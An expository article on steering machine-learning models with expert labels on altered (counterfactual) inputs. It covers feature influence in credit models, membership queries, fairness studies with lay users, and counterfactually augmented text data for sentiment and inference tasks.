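# Steering machine-learning models through expert labels on counterfactual inputs

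## What a label on a counterfactual input is

In supervised learning, a program infers a rule from examples that come with the right answers. To automate its loan decisions, for example, a bank collects past applications and attaches to each a *label*, the output it should have led to (here "approve" or "refuse"). A learning algorithm then searches for a rule, the *model*, that reproduces those labels. The model tends to work well on new applications that resemble the old ones, but there is no guarantee that it reaches its answers for good reasons. One remedy is to alter some of the applications and ask an expert for the right output in each altered case. Each altered case is a *counterfactual input*, a hypothetical case that the training data does not contain, usually made by changing a real one. The *labeller* is whoever supplies the right output, whether an expert, a crowd worker or a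 second model used in place of a person.

### Average error and its blind spot

Most learning algorithms choose a model by its average error. Write x for the features of a case (age, income and so on), y for its label and h(x) for the model's output. A loss function ℓ puts a number on each mistake; in the simplest version it is 0 when h(x) equals y and 1 when it does not. The quantity to make small is the *risk*,

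R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)],

which is the average loss over the *data distribution*, the population of real cases that the training data comes from. Nobody has the whole population, so the algorithm minimises the average over the N cases it does have:

R̂(h) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(h(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Neither formula contains a term for cases that do not occur. Two models that agree on every real case therefore have the same risk, even if they differ on other cases, and an algorithm that selects models by risk alone may return either. *Supervising Feature Influence* (Sen, Mardziel and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a credit decision in which young applicants have low incomes and older applicants have high ones.

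Suppose applicants differ in only two yes/no features, age (older or younger) and income (high or low), and the right decision depends on income alone. Each feature splits the applicants in half, and the two agree (older with high, younger with low) in 95% of cases. A model that is right about both common kinds of applicant can be right or wrong about each of the two rare kinds, so there are exactly four such models.

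| Applicant | Share of real cases | Share once age is reshuffled | Income-only model | Age-only model | Model that requires both | Model that accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older, high income | 47.5% | 25% | approve | approve | approve | approve |
| Younger, low income | 47.5% | 25% | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Younger, high income | 2.5% | 25% | approve | refuse | refuse | approve |
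| Older, low income | 2.5% | 25% | refuse | approve | refuse | approve |

The income-only and age-only models disagree on the bottom two rows, which make up 5% of real cases. Now reshuffle age: give every applicant a random age from the whole pool and leave income where it was. The link between the features disappears, all four kinds of applicant become equally common, and the same two models disagree on half the cases. (The reshuffled population is an example of a *counterfactual distribution*, and how often a model's own output flips under such a reshuffle is a natural measure of how much the model relies on the feature.)

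The models differ somewhat in average error, since the age-only model errs on 5% of real applicants and the income-only model on none. But about one in eight samples of forty applicants contains nobody from the bottom two rows, and on those samples all four models score perfectly. If the bank's data collection excludes people in those two rows altogether, more data of the same kind will never distinguish the models.

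Large systems have the same problem. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with equally strong results on held-out data, meaning real cases that the developers kept back for testing. In its examples from computer vision, medical imaging, language processing, clinical risk prediction and genomics, models that looked interchangeable in testing could behave very differently in deployment. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) treats training as underspecified by definition for *out-of-distribution data*, meaning cases from a different population than the training data, because the algorithm estimates its average error on one population and that leaves performance on any other unspecified.

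### Spurious and causal features

Income in the loan example is a *causal feature*. It helps determine the right label, so its relation to the label holds in new settings. Age is a *spurious feature*. It predicts the label in the training data but doesn't help determine it, so the relation can fail elsewhere. *Towards Trustworthy and Aligned Machine Learning* (Liu, Chaudhary and Wang, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that has to tell sea turtles from tortoises. Most photographs of sea turtles have a blue background, so a model that minimises average error will probably rely on the background colour, whereas a marine biologist would look at the feet or the shell.

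Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton argue in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019) that standard statistical tools cannot distinguish spurious associations from other ones. Training exploits any feature that carries information about the label, and the blue background in seagull photos carries a lot. They therefore take the distinction from the study of causation. An association is spurious when it comes from confounding, such as a common cause of the feature and the label, and there is no causal path, direct or indirect, from one to the other. The test is to imagine an intervention. A seagull moved off the beach would still be a seagull, so the association between the background and the label is spurious.

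Liu and colleagues treat the pixels of a photograph as what causes human annotators to label it as they do. They keep "causal" and "spurious" in quotation marks because the features one wants a model to use depend on the purpose, and in questions of fairness those features need not be causal in the usual sense. In credit decisions, for example, age might well help to predict repayment, but it might still be wrong for a lender to use it. Sen and colleagues note that using income may be justifiable even if it leads to more approvals in one age group than in another, while using age directly, or a correlate such as postcode, may not be. An expert who answers "approve" may therefore be predicting repayment or applying a norm about lending, and the label alone doesn't show which.

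### Inventing a case and asking for its label

In learning theory, a request for a label on a counterfactual input is called a *membership query*. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines it as a query in which the learner picks any element of a universe and asks whether it belongs to an unknown target set. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner doesn't choose which cases are labeled. In one of the paper's examples, the universe is all pairs of poker hands, and the target set is the pairs in which the first hand beats the second. The learner can make up a pair, such as two twos against two jacks, and an oracle (the source of answers) replies "no".

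Angluin compared this with several stronger kinds of query. In an *equivalence query*, the learner submits a whole rule and receives either a "yes" or a case on which the rule fails. She thought it might be unreasonable to expect a domain expert to answer such queries correctly, but reasonable to ask one to classify cases that the system has generated. She also noted that the system may have difficulty generating some cases, such as a complete simulated X-ray of a possible tumour with exactly the features in question.

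In the loan example, two membership queries, one about a younger applicant with a high income and one about an older applicant with a low income, are enough to single out one of the four models in the table. But twenty yes/no features give more than a million kinds of applicant, and Angluin proved that some targets force a learner to ask about nearly all the possible cases. If the target is one unknown string of n binary digits, the learner may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries, because each "no" rules out only one string. *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) also warns that finitely many membership labels usually do not determine the whole target. The choice of which cases to ask about therefore matters a great deal.

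A label on a counterfactual input also depends on whether a person can give one. Baum and Lang tested membership queries on human subjects in 1992, as Bary recounts in *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (2015). To help their algorithm find the boundary between images of two digits, such as a 5 and a 7, a person scanned through intermediate images with a mouse and clicked on one that seemed to be at the edge of recognisability. Three standard methods that used additional real examples did better, as did a crude baseline that put the boundary halfway between the two images. Many researchers concluded that membership queries had no practical use, but Bary blames the task, because finding the border between two digits is not intuitive for people.

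In 2012, Awasthi and colleagues proposed *local* queries as a way around this difficulty. The learner makes a local query by changing a real example slightly, such as one word in a sentence it has already seen. The hope is that a case close to a natural one will still look natural to the labeller. Bary took the idea further and proved that, under a certain assumption about the data, even queries that change a single feature allow a learner to find logical formulas that are hard to learn from examples alone. The proof that these formulas are hard to learn depends on decision trees also being hard to learn, which theorists generally suspect. A counterfactual input is usually a local query.

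### Three uses of the word "counterfactual"

Neighbouring literatures use "counterfactual" for three different things, and an expert who confuses them will answer the wrong question.

An expert who labels an altered input is judging what the model should output if it received such a case. The case is hypothetical, and there may be no real applicant or photograph that matches it.

Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, propose asking clinicians what they think would have happened to a real patient under a different treatment. The answer, called a *counterfactual annotation*, is an estimate of an outcome. It can be right or wrong in a more straightforward sense than a judgement on an altered input, because the other treatment has some average result in patients of that kind, even though this patient did not receive it.

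In the oversight of autonomous systems, the consultation itself may be hypothetical. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that consults a human on a very small random share of its decisions and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have told it to do. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* page lists Paul Christiano as the investigator on a grant to study the idea. When the system does consult a human, the decision is real, and the human is asked what the system should do.

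### Holding the rest fixed or letting it change

Altering an input introduces an ambiguity about what else should change with it. Suppose the bank shows its expert the file of an older applicant with a high income and asks what the right decision would be if this applicant were younger. Two readings of this question are valid. The expert may change only the age, keep the high income, and answer "approve", or may also lower the income, because younger people mostly earn less, and answer "refuse".

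*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) gives the example of a loan applicant who earns $75,000 a year and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender adds the salary to five times the balance and compares the sum with 225,000. This applicant scores 200,000 and is refused. If the salary rises to $85,000 and the balance stays the same, the score is 210,000, which is still a refusal. But if people in this population save 30% of their salary, the extra $10,000 also adds $3,000 to the balance, and the score is exactly 225,000. A slightly larger raise would clear the threshold. An expert using the same rule would refuse the applicant with that larger raise if they assumed the balance stayed fixed, and approve if they assumed it rose with the salary.

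In most work on fairness, changing one attribute in a counterfactual also changes whatever causally depends on it. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) asks whether a decision would have been the same had a protected attribute such as sex been different, and holds constant only what does not causally depend on that attribute. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) insists that turning a male university applicant into his female counterpart also requires adjusting whatever else his sex affected. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) points out that ignoring these causal connections makes counterfactual fairness indistinguishable from individual fairness, the simpler requirement that similar people get similar treatment.

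Mixed readings also exist. In a recruitment example in *Simulating counterfactuals* (2023), changing an applicant's gender may change the given name, but education stays the same because it directly affects job performance. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) develops a reading in which the causes of the changed feature may change along with its effects, so a higher salary would imply, say, longer training.

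The choice between these readings affects whether a label can help steer the model. If the income changes with the age, the altered applicant usually ends up among the ordinary younger people with low incomes, whom both the income-only model and the age-only model refuse. The label then fits both models and doesn't help choose between them. If the income stays fixed, the altered applicant is a younger person with a high income, about whom the two models disagree. Sen and colleagues vary one feature and fix the others for this reason. However, some of the resulting cases are bizarre, such as a twenty-year-old applicant with thirty years in the same job, and it is hard to know how much weight to give an expert's opinion on them.

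If other features are allowed to change along with the edited one, the expert needs a causal account of the features as well as a view of the case. For example, whether an applicant's income would change with age depends on why the two are correlated. If pay rises over a career, a younger version of the applicant would earn less. If the bank's older customers are rich only because it advertises to rich pensioners, changing the applicant's age would not change their income. Two experts with different causal accounts will give different labels. Whoever collects the labels should specify whether the other features are held fixed or allowed to change.

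### Counterfactual explanations

A *counterfactual explanation* also involves an altered input, but no expert labels it. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people who receive an automated decision. In its example, a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that the bank would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. An algorithm finds the explanation by searching for a small change to the input that flips the model's output, with all other variables held constant. Karimi and colleagues note that the explanation given to the applicant in the savings example might be a salary of $100,000 or a balance of $30,000, although a raise to just over $85,000 would be enough because the higher salary would also increase the applicant's savings.

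Statements of this kind describe what the model's output depends on, and Wachter and colleagues state that this need not reflect reality. If somebody trusts a person for being a Capricorn, "you would not trust him if he were a Leo" is a correct explanation of a silly belief. Similarly, if the age-only model refuses a younger applicant with a high income, it is correct to explain that an older applicant would have got the loan. This explanation does not change the model. If an expert looks at the same file and answers "approve", that answer contradicts the model's decision, and the bank can add it to the training data.

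## Credit decisions: labelling cases in which one feature has been changed

A single "approve" label from an expert will have little effect on a model trained on thousands of past applications. Sen and colleagues built a procedure that uses many such labels. A program measures how much the model relies on each feature, and an expert picks a feature whose role looks wrong. A labeller then gives the right output for applications in which only that feature has changed, and the bank retrains the model on these labels.

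### How often a decision flips

The procedure requires a numerical measure of how much a model relies on a feature. Datta, Sen and Zick, two of whom helped design the procedure, had earlier developed such a measure in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. They imagine a moving company that uses a computer program to help with hiring. The program's inputs include gender and the ability to lift heavy weights, which are correlated, and it approves 20% of the women. When an analyst replaces the gender entry in every woman's file with a random value, the number of women approved does not change. When the analyst does the same with lifting ability, women's hiring rises by 20%. So the program uses lifting ability and ignores gender, though a count of hires by gender would have suggested otherwise. The analyst can run this test by submitting files and recording the decisions,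 without seeing how the program works inside.

For a single applicant, one can ask how likely it is that a random replacement of one feature changes the decision. When it does, Datta and colleagues call the feature *pivotal*. The average of this probability over all applicants is the *average unary influence* of the feature ("unary" because only one feature changes at a time):

ι_f(h) = Pr[h(X) ≠ h(X′)].

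Here h is the model and X is a real case drawn at random. X′ is the same case with the value of feature f replaced by its value in a second, independently drawn case.

In the loan example, the income-only model does not use age, so the influence of age is 0. In the age-only model, the new age differs from the old one half the time and flips the decision whenever it does, so the influence is 0.5. The influence is 0.25 in the model that requires both a high income and an older applicant, because age affects the decision only for the half of applicants with high incomes. It is also 0.25 in the model that accepts applicants who meet either condition, since there age affects the decision only for the half with low incomes. None of these values depends on how strongly age and income are correlated among real applicants.

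Half of all redraws of an evenly split yes/no feature return the old value, so age can have an influence of at most 0.5. If a feature holds for one applicant in ten, the new value differs from the old one only 18% of the time, so the feature's influence is 0.18 even in a model that uses nothing else. A model can therefore rely heavily on a rare feature even when that feature's influence is low. The measure also doesn't show the direction of an effect, so a model that approves the young and refuses the old scores the same as one that does the opposite.

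### Agreement on altered cases limits the difference in influence

Suppose the expert has a rule g, meaning the outputs that the expert would give if asked about every possible case. The bank wants its model h to rely on each feature about as much as g does. Theorem 2 in *Supervising Feature Influence* gives a sufficient condition:

|ι_f(h) − ι_f(g)| ≤ Pr[h(X) ≠ g(X)] + Pr[h(X′) ≠ g(X′)].

In words, the two influences differ by at most the sum of two disagreement rates, one on real cases and one on altered cases.

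If h and g agree on both a real case and its altered version, then either both outputs flip between the two versions or neither does. So whenever h flips and g does not, the two must disagree on the real case or on the altered one. The probability that h flips is therefore at most the probability that g flips plus the two disagreement rates. Swapping h and g gives the bound in the other direction.

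If a model disagrees with the expert on 3% of real applications and 5% of altered ones, the altered feature's influence in the model can differ from its influence in the expert's rule by at most 8 percentage points. For example, if age has an influence of 0.02 in the expert's rule, it has an influence of at most 0.10 in the model. For the income-only and age-only models, which disagree on 5% of real applicants and half of the altered ones, the bound is 55 points and the true difference is 50. If the rare kinds of applicant never occur in the real population, the bound is also 50 points and cannot be improved.

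The converse of the theorem is false. In both the model that requires both features and the model that accepts either, age and income each have an influence of 0.25, yet the models disagree about both of the rare kinds of applicant. Someone who sees only the influences can't tell the two models apart, but one label on a younger applicant with a high income is enough to do so. Correcting a model therefore requires labels, and the influences are useful mainly for deciding which cases to have labelled.

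A bank would estimate both disagreement rates from samples. If the model and the expert disagree on 10 of 200 altered applications, the estimate is 5%, plus or minus about 3 percentage points. The theorem also assumes that the expert follows a fixed rule, so the same application always gets the same answer. If the expert mislabels a random 10% of altered cases, a model that perfectly copies their intended rule will still appear to disagree with them 10% of the time, and the bound loosens by 10 percentage points.

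### What ordinary training leaves open

Ordinary training reduces only the disagreement over real cases. As a result, according to Theorem 1 in Sen and colleagues' paper, a feature's influence is "unconstrained" when the data distribution differs from the counterfactual distribution, so that reshuffling the feature produces cases of a kind that the real data lack. The text around the theorem makes the strong claim that minimising average error cannot distinguish between models that agree on the training distribution but in which features have wildly different influences.

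The formal statement is weaker than that. Under Definition 2, a single model in which a feature has an influence of 0.5 is enough to make the feature "unconstrained". Suppose the bank's real applicants are spread evenly over the four combinations of age and income. The training data then cover every kind of applicant, and only the income-only model makes no errors, so the data leave no choice of model. But income has an influence of 0.5 in that model, which already meets the definition. Proving that a feature is unconstrained in this sense therefore shows that a model can rely on it heavily, but not that a second model, just as good on real cases, relies on it lightly, as the prose description requires.

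The stronger claim does hold in some situations, and Theorem 2 helps to measure how much the real data leave undecided. Let q be the share of altered cases that do not occur in the real data. Two models that agree on every real case can disagree only on that share, so the feature's influence in one differs from its influence in the other by at most q. The difference can be exactly q if the other features determine the right answer for every real case. One model then gives each altered case outside the data the same output as the case it came from, and a second model gives it the opposite output. Both are perfect on real cases, but the feature's influence is 0 in the first and q in the second. With the two rare kinds of applicant missing, q is one half, and the two models are the income-only and the age-only model. If only 2% of altered cases fell outside the data, the same construction would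 be possible, but the influences would differ by at most 0.02, which would hardly matter.

Real data seldom have such clean holes, and a bank will usually accept a model that is slightly worse than the best. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) considers every model whose loss is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. These models form the *Rashomon set*, and the range from the lowest to the highest reliance on a feature within it is called *model class reliance*. The same kind of range can be computed for influence. In the loan example, the two mixed models err on 2.5% of real cases, halfway between the error rates of the income-only and age-only models. If the bank tolerates no extra error, the influence of age must be 0. If it tolerates 2.5 percentage points, the influence can be up to 0.25, and with 5 points it can be up to 0.5.

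For small decision trees, *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) describes a program that finds the range of a feature's importance by listing all the good trees, or by sampling from them when there are too many to list. A feature matters in every good model if the lower end of its range is high, and matters little in all of them if the upper end is low. A range from near zero to a large value means that the data don't determine how important the feature is. A bank could compute these ranges before paying an expert for any labels.

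### The loop and its two experts

Sen and colleagues call their method *counterfactual active learning*. In active learning, the learner chooses the cases for which it wants labels. Each round goes as follows:

1. A program computes the influence of every feature in the current model.
2. An expert, the *auditor*, looks at these influences and picks a feature to work on.
3. The program draws altered cases by taking real ones and replacing the chosen feature with values from other randomly chosen cases.
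4. A second expert, the *labeller*, gives the right output for each altered case.
5. The learning algorithm retrains the model on the old data together with the new labels.

In an example round, the bank has 1,000 past applications, half from older people with high incomes and half from younger people with low incomes, and training has produced the age-only model. The program reports an influence of 0.5 for age and 0 for income, and the auditor objects to age. The program then draws 200 altered files, about 50 for each of the four combinations of age and income. The labeller, who judges by income, disagrees with the model on about 100 of them. Each of the two mixed models would be wrong on about 50. Retraining uses all 1,200 cases, and of the four models, only the income-only model makes no errors on them.

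Even if the two rare kinds of applicant made up 5% of this bank's population, 200 ordinary labels would include only about ten of them. The altered sample isn't perfectly efficient either, since about half of the redraws return the old age, leaving the file unaltered. The program could leave those files out, but it would then have to correct for the omission when estimating how often the model and the labeller disagree on the counterfactual distribution.

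An auditor has to know what a credit decision may depend on, and perhaps what the law allows, but doesn't have to judge individual applications. A labeller has to judge applications but doesn't have to know anything about the model. In a bank, a compliance officer might be the auditor and an experienced loan officer the labeller. One person could do both jobs, but an auditor who already suspects the model of using age might let that suspicion influence the labels they give the altered cases.

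The two experts' mistakes also have different consequences. If the auditor picks a harmless feature, the bank pays for labels that are correct but improve the model little. If the labeller is wrong, the error goes into the training data. A labeller who thinks that young people are bad with money will refuse the younger applicant with a high income, and the retrained model will depend on age as a result. Theorem 2 applies in that case too, and guarantees that a model which agrees closely with the labeller relies on age roughly as much as the labeller does.

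### Experiments on census, arrest and loan data

Sen and colleagues tested the loop on three data sets. The first, *adult*, is part of the census, and the task is to predict income from 13 demographic factors such as age and marital status. The second, *arrests*, comes from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, and the task is to predict a history of arrests from six features, including drug and alcohol use. The third consists of loans made through the company Lending Club, and the task is to use 19 financial variables to predict a *charge-off*, which is a loan the lender has written off as a loss.

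A model trained on the full data stood in for the human labeller, and its influences were the target. To create a model that needed correcting, the experimenters deleted part of the data. They attached random labels to the cases, trained a short decision tree on them, and used the resulting arbitrary rule to decide which cases to keep. This imitates biased data collection and produces links between features that the full data do not have. They then trained a starting model on a random part of what remained.

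From there, the loop ran for 20 rounds with 200 labels in each, and the experimenters averaged the results over 50 runs. They compared three ways of spending the labels:

| Arm | Who picks the feature | Which cases get labels |
|---|---|---|
| Guided | A rule that takes the feature with the largest gap in influence | Altered cases |
| Random | Chance | Altered cases |
| Ordinary data | Nobody | Fresh cases from the biased data |

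With logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, the guided arm brought the features' influences close to the labeller's. The random arm did too, but more slowly. In the ordinary-data arm, the influences barely changed. All three arms used the same number of labels, so the difference can't be explained by the number of labels added. This supports the method's main idea, that which inputs are labelled matters more than how many.

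The extra training did not increase the error on held-out cases from the biased data, and it reduced the error on the full data, which included cases deleted from the training data. Sen and colleagues regard this as a side effect of bringing the model closer to the labeller's way of deciding, which also improved its predictions on the deleted cases. Decision trees and random forests (collections of decision trees that vote) moved similarly towards the labeller's influences.

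The success of the random arm matters for the auditor's role because the guided rule could subtract the labeller's exact influences from the model's, whereas a human auditor has at best a rough idea of how much age should count. On the arrest data, the guided and random arms did about equally well, which Sen and colleagues attribute to the small number of features. Random selection picks any given feature every sixth round on average when there are six, but only about once in the whole experiment with the 19 loan variables, so a competent auditor helps more when the data have many features.

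### What the stand-in labeller leaves out

A model is an unusually convenient labeller because it labels every case and always gives the same case the same label. It even labels impossible cases, such as a twenty-year-old with thirty years in the same job. The experiments used 4,000 labels per run, which would take a loan officer about 67 hours at one minute per application.

Sen and colleagues acknowledge assuming that all labels are equally certain and equally cheap. They note that labelling cases far from the real data might require real experiments. In lending, this could mean making loans to the kinds of people the bank normally refuses and waiting to see who repays. They leave to later work how to get labels for remote cases at all and how to design an algorithm that accounts for the cost of each label. Such an algorithm might select a moderately informative case near the data over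 a very informative one that nobody can judge.

Treating the labeller's influences as the truth is also a problem, because the labeller learned from the full data, which have gaps of their own. In a census, for example, hardly anyone is both very young and widowed. When the loop produced such a person, the labeller had learned from few similar cases, and another model with the same accuracy on the full data might have given a different answer. The experiments show that the loop can transfer one model's reliance on features to another. They don't show whether the first model relied on the right features, and a human expert might do better or worse than the stand-in in this respect.

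The good results on accuracy may not carry over to human labellers either. The stand-in labeller had learned from the recorded outcomes, so its labels were mostly consistent with them. A human who applies a norm about lending may give labels that conflict with those outcomes. Retraining on such labels could lower the measured accuracy even if it worked as intended.

### Trials with people

No published study appears to have had human experts label altered loan applications and then used those labels to steer a model. Several have tried parts of this process, mostly with potential applicants rather than loan officers. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) includes a human who judges altered images.

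The auditor's role has had the most attention. Luo, Nakao and colleagues (2025), in *I think this is fair*, asked people without AI training which features they would check in a credit model, and in what order of priority. The model was a logistic regression on the German Credit data, a standard set of 1,000 applicants with 20 features each. The 26 participants in the analysis chose far more than the legally protected features, and they tolerated less unfairness than experts usually do. The researchers excluded another four recruits because they cared about which features the model should use, not how its decisions affected different groups. This focus on features makes those four the closest to auditors in Sen and colleagues' sense.

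A follow-up study, *Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026), gave participants more scope to reason this way. It had 18 people turn their ideas of fairness into measurable rules for a model built on the same data. Twelve of them wrote rules about how the model may use its features. One participant required that credit history and savings count, that gender and age have zero weight, and that credit history outweigh everything else. In a logistic regression, a feature with zero weight has no influence on the prediction, so an auditor could apply such a rule as written. The rule would not catch a model that used age indirectly through a proxy, a feature that carries nearly the same information.

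Nine participants thought that the model should not have certain features at all, and eight would have let it have them as long as they counted for little or nothing. One wanted to leave out gender and telephone ownership but could understand why a bank might treat some age groups as riskier. Each session took about 95 minutes, with a researcher there to explain the model and help participants put their ideas into formal terms. Lay people can therefore do an auditor's work if they get that much support, but the choice of feature will depend on whom the bank asks. This is somewhat less worrying because results from the random arm of Sen and colleagues' experiments suggest that a poor choice of feature mainly adds time.

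*Human-in-the-loop Fairness* (Taka, Nakao and colleagues, 2023) comes closest to testing the labeller's role. The researchers showed 58 lay users a credit model's decisions on 1,000 real applications. The users could choose which decisions to look at, mark them as fair or unfair, and suggest how much each feature should count. If a user marked a decision as unfair, the researchers added the case to the training data with the decision reversed. They also weighted the cases so that the original 70,000 training cases would not drown out the users' answers.

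The effects were small. When the researchers retrained one model on all participants' labels, accuracy fell from 66.6% to 66.1%, or to 65.0% if they used only the decisions marked unfair. One of their fairness measures was the acceptance rate of the least favoured group divided by that of the most favoured, so 1 means equal rates. This ratio rose from 0.76 to 0.77 for gender and from 0.46 to 0.47 for age. The researchers also trained a separate model for each participant, and the gender ratio got worse for about a quarter of them. *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness* (2022) had similarly found that users' changes to feature weights improved fairness overall, but that some users' input made it worse.

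The weights that Taka and colleagues' participants proposed partly explain this. The 28 people who changed the weight of gender cut it by 73% on average, while the 23 who changed that of age raised it by 63% on average. The feature that most people adjusted was whether the applicant owned a car, and they wanted it to count for much less. An auditor drawn from this group might well have told the bank that its model gave too little weight to age.

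In a second study, Taka and colleagues retrained the model after each answer and showed 66 participants how accuracy and fairness had changed. The participants got some of the feedback that Sen and colleagues' auditor gets between rounds, but the program showed them differences between groups rather than the influence of each feature.

Both studies used real applications, which makes them closer to the ordinary-data arm than to the guided one. The answers are also hard to interpret, because someone who marks the refusal of a young applicant as unfair may object to the use of age or may think that this applicant can afford the loan. Taka and colleagues suspect that many of their participants were thinking about affordability, because so many of the features the participants adjusted concerned income, employment and property. If the same person also judged a copy of the application in which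 only the age had changed, comparing the two answers would show whether age made a difference to them.

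## Text: people rewrite an example until its label changes

A program can change the age on a loan application and leave everything else alone, because age has its own field. Film reviews have no separate fields for genre or the writer's opinion. Kaushik and colleagues knew of no tool that could separate these features in raw text, so they gave people a text and a new label and asked them to rewrite the text until the new label was correct. The originals and the rewritten versions together make up *counterfactually augmented data*.

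The reversal also changes which feature is edited. Sen and colleagues' procedure changes the suspect feature, such as age. An editor who had to turn a typical refusal (younger, low income) into an approval would raise the income and leave the age as it was. This produces a younger applicant with a high income, for whom the income-only and age-only models give different predictions. The editor only needs to know what the decision should depend on, so nobody has to suspect the model of using age.

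### Instructions, checks and cost

Kaushik and colleagues asked the editors to make the text fit its new label, keep it coherent, and change nothing that didn't need changing. They recruited the editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and accepted only US residents with a good record on at least 500 earlier tasks. Of the 713 workers who took part, 518 wrote edits used in the final data. Revising took about five minutes for a review and about four for a sentence. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, and the whole collection cost $10,778.

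The reviews, half positive and half negative, came from the film website IMDb. Two workers revised each of about 2,500 reviews. The researchers inspected every revision and rejected about 2% because they were spam or hadn't changed the review's opinion. They dropped 60 reviews that had no acceptable revision. For each of the others, they kept one revision chosen at random, which gave them 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

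One negative review described "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" and gave the film 3 stars out of 10. The editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and the 3 to an 8. The word "sports" now appears once with a negative label and once with a positive one, so it can't help a model tell the two versions apart. The same thing happens to genre words across the whole data set. Suppose 80 of the 100 reviews that mention horror are negative, so "horror" is a useful sign of a negative review. If each of the 100 is paired with a revised version that keeps the word but reverses the label, 100 of the 200 reviews are negative and the word no longer predicts the label.

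The second task was *natural language inference*, in which a model labels a pair of sentences as entailment if the first (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradiction if the first contradicts the second, and neutral if it does neither. If the premise is "An older man with glasses raises his eyebrows in surprise", the hypothesis "The man has no glasses" is a contradiction. Changing the hypothesis to "The man wears glasses" makes the label entailment, and changing it to "The man wears bifocals" makes it neutral, since his glasses may not be bifocals.

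Other edits kept the hypothesis and changed the premise. A premise about a girl with a tennis ball in her left pocket entails that she has a ball in her pocket, but it no longer does once the editor deletes the pocket. Editors revised each of the two sentences once for each of the two other labels, so every original pair led to four revised pairs. Three other workers then judged whether each pair's label was correct, and the researchers settled split votes. About 9% of the data was discarded. These votes are labels on altered cases, as in the credit procedure. Only the researchers checked the revised reviews, without an independent vote.

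### Results with the models of 2019

Kaushik and colleagues trained five kinds of model on the reviews. The table shows three of them: a support vector machine (SVM), which here adds up weights for individual words; a bidirectional LSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions; and BERT, a larger network already trained on a large amount of general text. Each cell gives the accuracy on original reviews, then on revised ones.

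| Training data | SVM | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,707 original reviews | 80.0% / 51.0% | 79.3% / 55.7% | 87.4% / 82.2% |
| 1,707 revised reviews | 58.3% / 91.2% | 62.5% / 89.1% | 80.4% / 90.8% |
| Both (3,400) | 83.7% / 87.3% | 81.5% / 92.0% | 88.5% / 95.1% |
| 3,400 original reviews | 85.1% / 54.3% | 80.4% / 59.6% | 90.2% / 86.1% |
| 19,000 original reviews | 87.8% / 60.9% | 86.3% / 68.0% | 93.2% / 88.3% |

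The LSTM's accuracy fell from 79.3% on original reviews to 55.7% on revised ones, where guessing would give about 50%. Training on both kinds raised its accuracy to 81.7% on original reviews and 92.0% on revised ones, according to the paper's introduction, though its table gives 81.5% for original reviews. Training on eleven times as many original reviews instead raised the LSTM's accuracy on revised ones only to 68.0%. BERT had less to gain, perhaps because the spurious patterns did not hold in the larger body of text it had already been trained on.

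The same pool of workers, under the same instructions, wrote the revised test reviews and the revised training reviews. A model may therefore do well on the revised test reviews partly by learning the editors' habits. BERT could tell original from revised reviews 77.3% of the time. Reviews from other sources make a better test. On Amazon product reviews, the LSTM trained on original and revised film reviews scored 82.7%, compared with 65.9% for one trained on the same number of reviews, all original. Across five models and three outside sources, training on both kinds of review gave the higher score in 14 of 15 comparisons.

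The size of that advantage is less certain. In *Explaining the Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2021) repeated the comparison with equal numbers of positive and negative test reviews and a slightly different recurrent network. The gain on Amazon reviews shrank from 16.8 percentage points to 2.5. The next section covers cases in which augmentation failed on out-of-distribution data.

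BERT trained on about 1,670 original sentence pairs scored 72.2% on original pairs, 59.5% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 39.7% on pairs with a revised premise. Adding all the revised pairs to the training data raised these scores to 73.5%, 69.6% and 64.6%. Training on an equally large set of only original pairs gave a higher score on original pairs (77.8%) but only 44.6% on pairs with a revised premise. Training on 500,000 original pairs raised the revised-premise score to only 54.3%.

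A further experiment shows why the revised premises were so hard. An LSTM given only the hypotheses still got 69.0% of the original pairs right. Its answer can't change when only the premise changes, so if it was right about an original pair, it is wrong about both versions with a revised premise. If it was wrong about the original, it is right about exactly one of the two. Its accuracy on revised premises should then be half of 31%, or 15.5%, and the measured figure was 15.4%. When Kaushik and colleagues trained this hypothesis-only network on original and revised pairs together, it got only 44.0% of the original pairs right, because the hypothesis alone no longer predicted the label as well in the training data.

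### How much two editors agree

Two workers revised each review, so Kaushik and colleagues could compare which words each worker had changed. To measure the overlap, the researchers divided the number of positions that both workers had changed by the number that at least one had changed. The overlap averaged 25.5%, falling from 41.6% for reviews of up to 50 words to 16.2% for the longest ones. If each worker changes 20 words, an overlap of 25.5% means they have about 8 in common.

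Two editors can both follow the instructions and still produce revisions with little overlap, because there are many ways to reverse an opinion. In one revision, the editor replaced "captivating" with "mind numbing", put "deep" and "realistic" in scare quotes and added "who are they kidding?". Another editor could have replaced only the adjectives.

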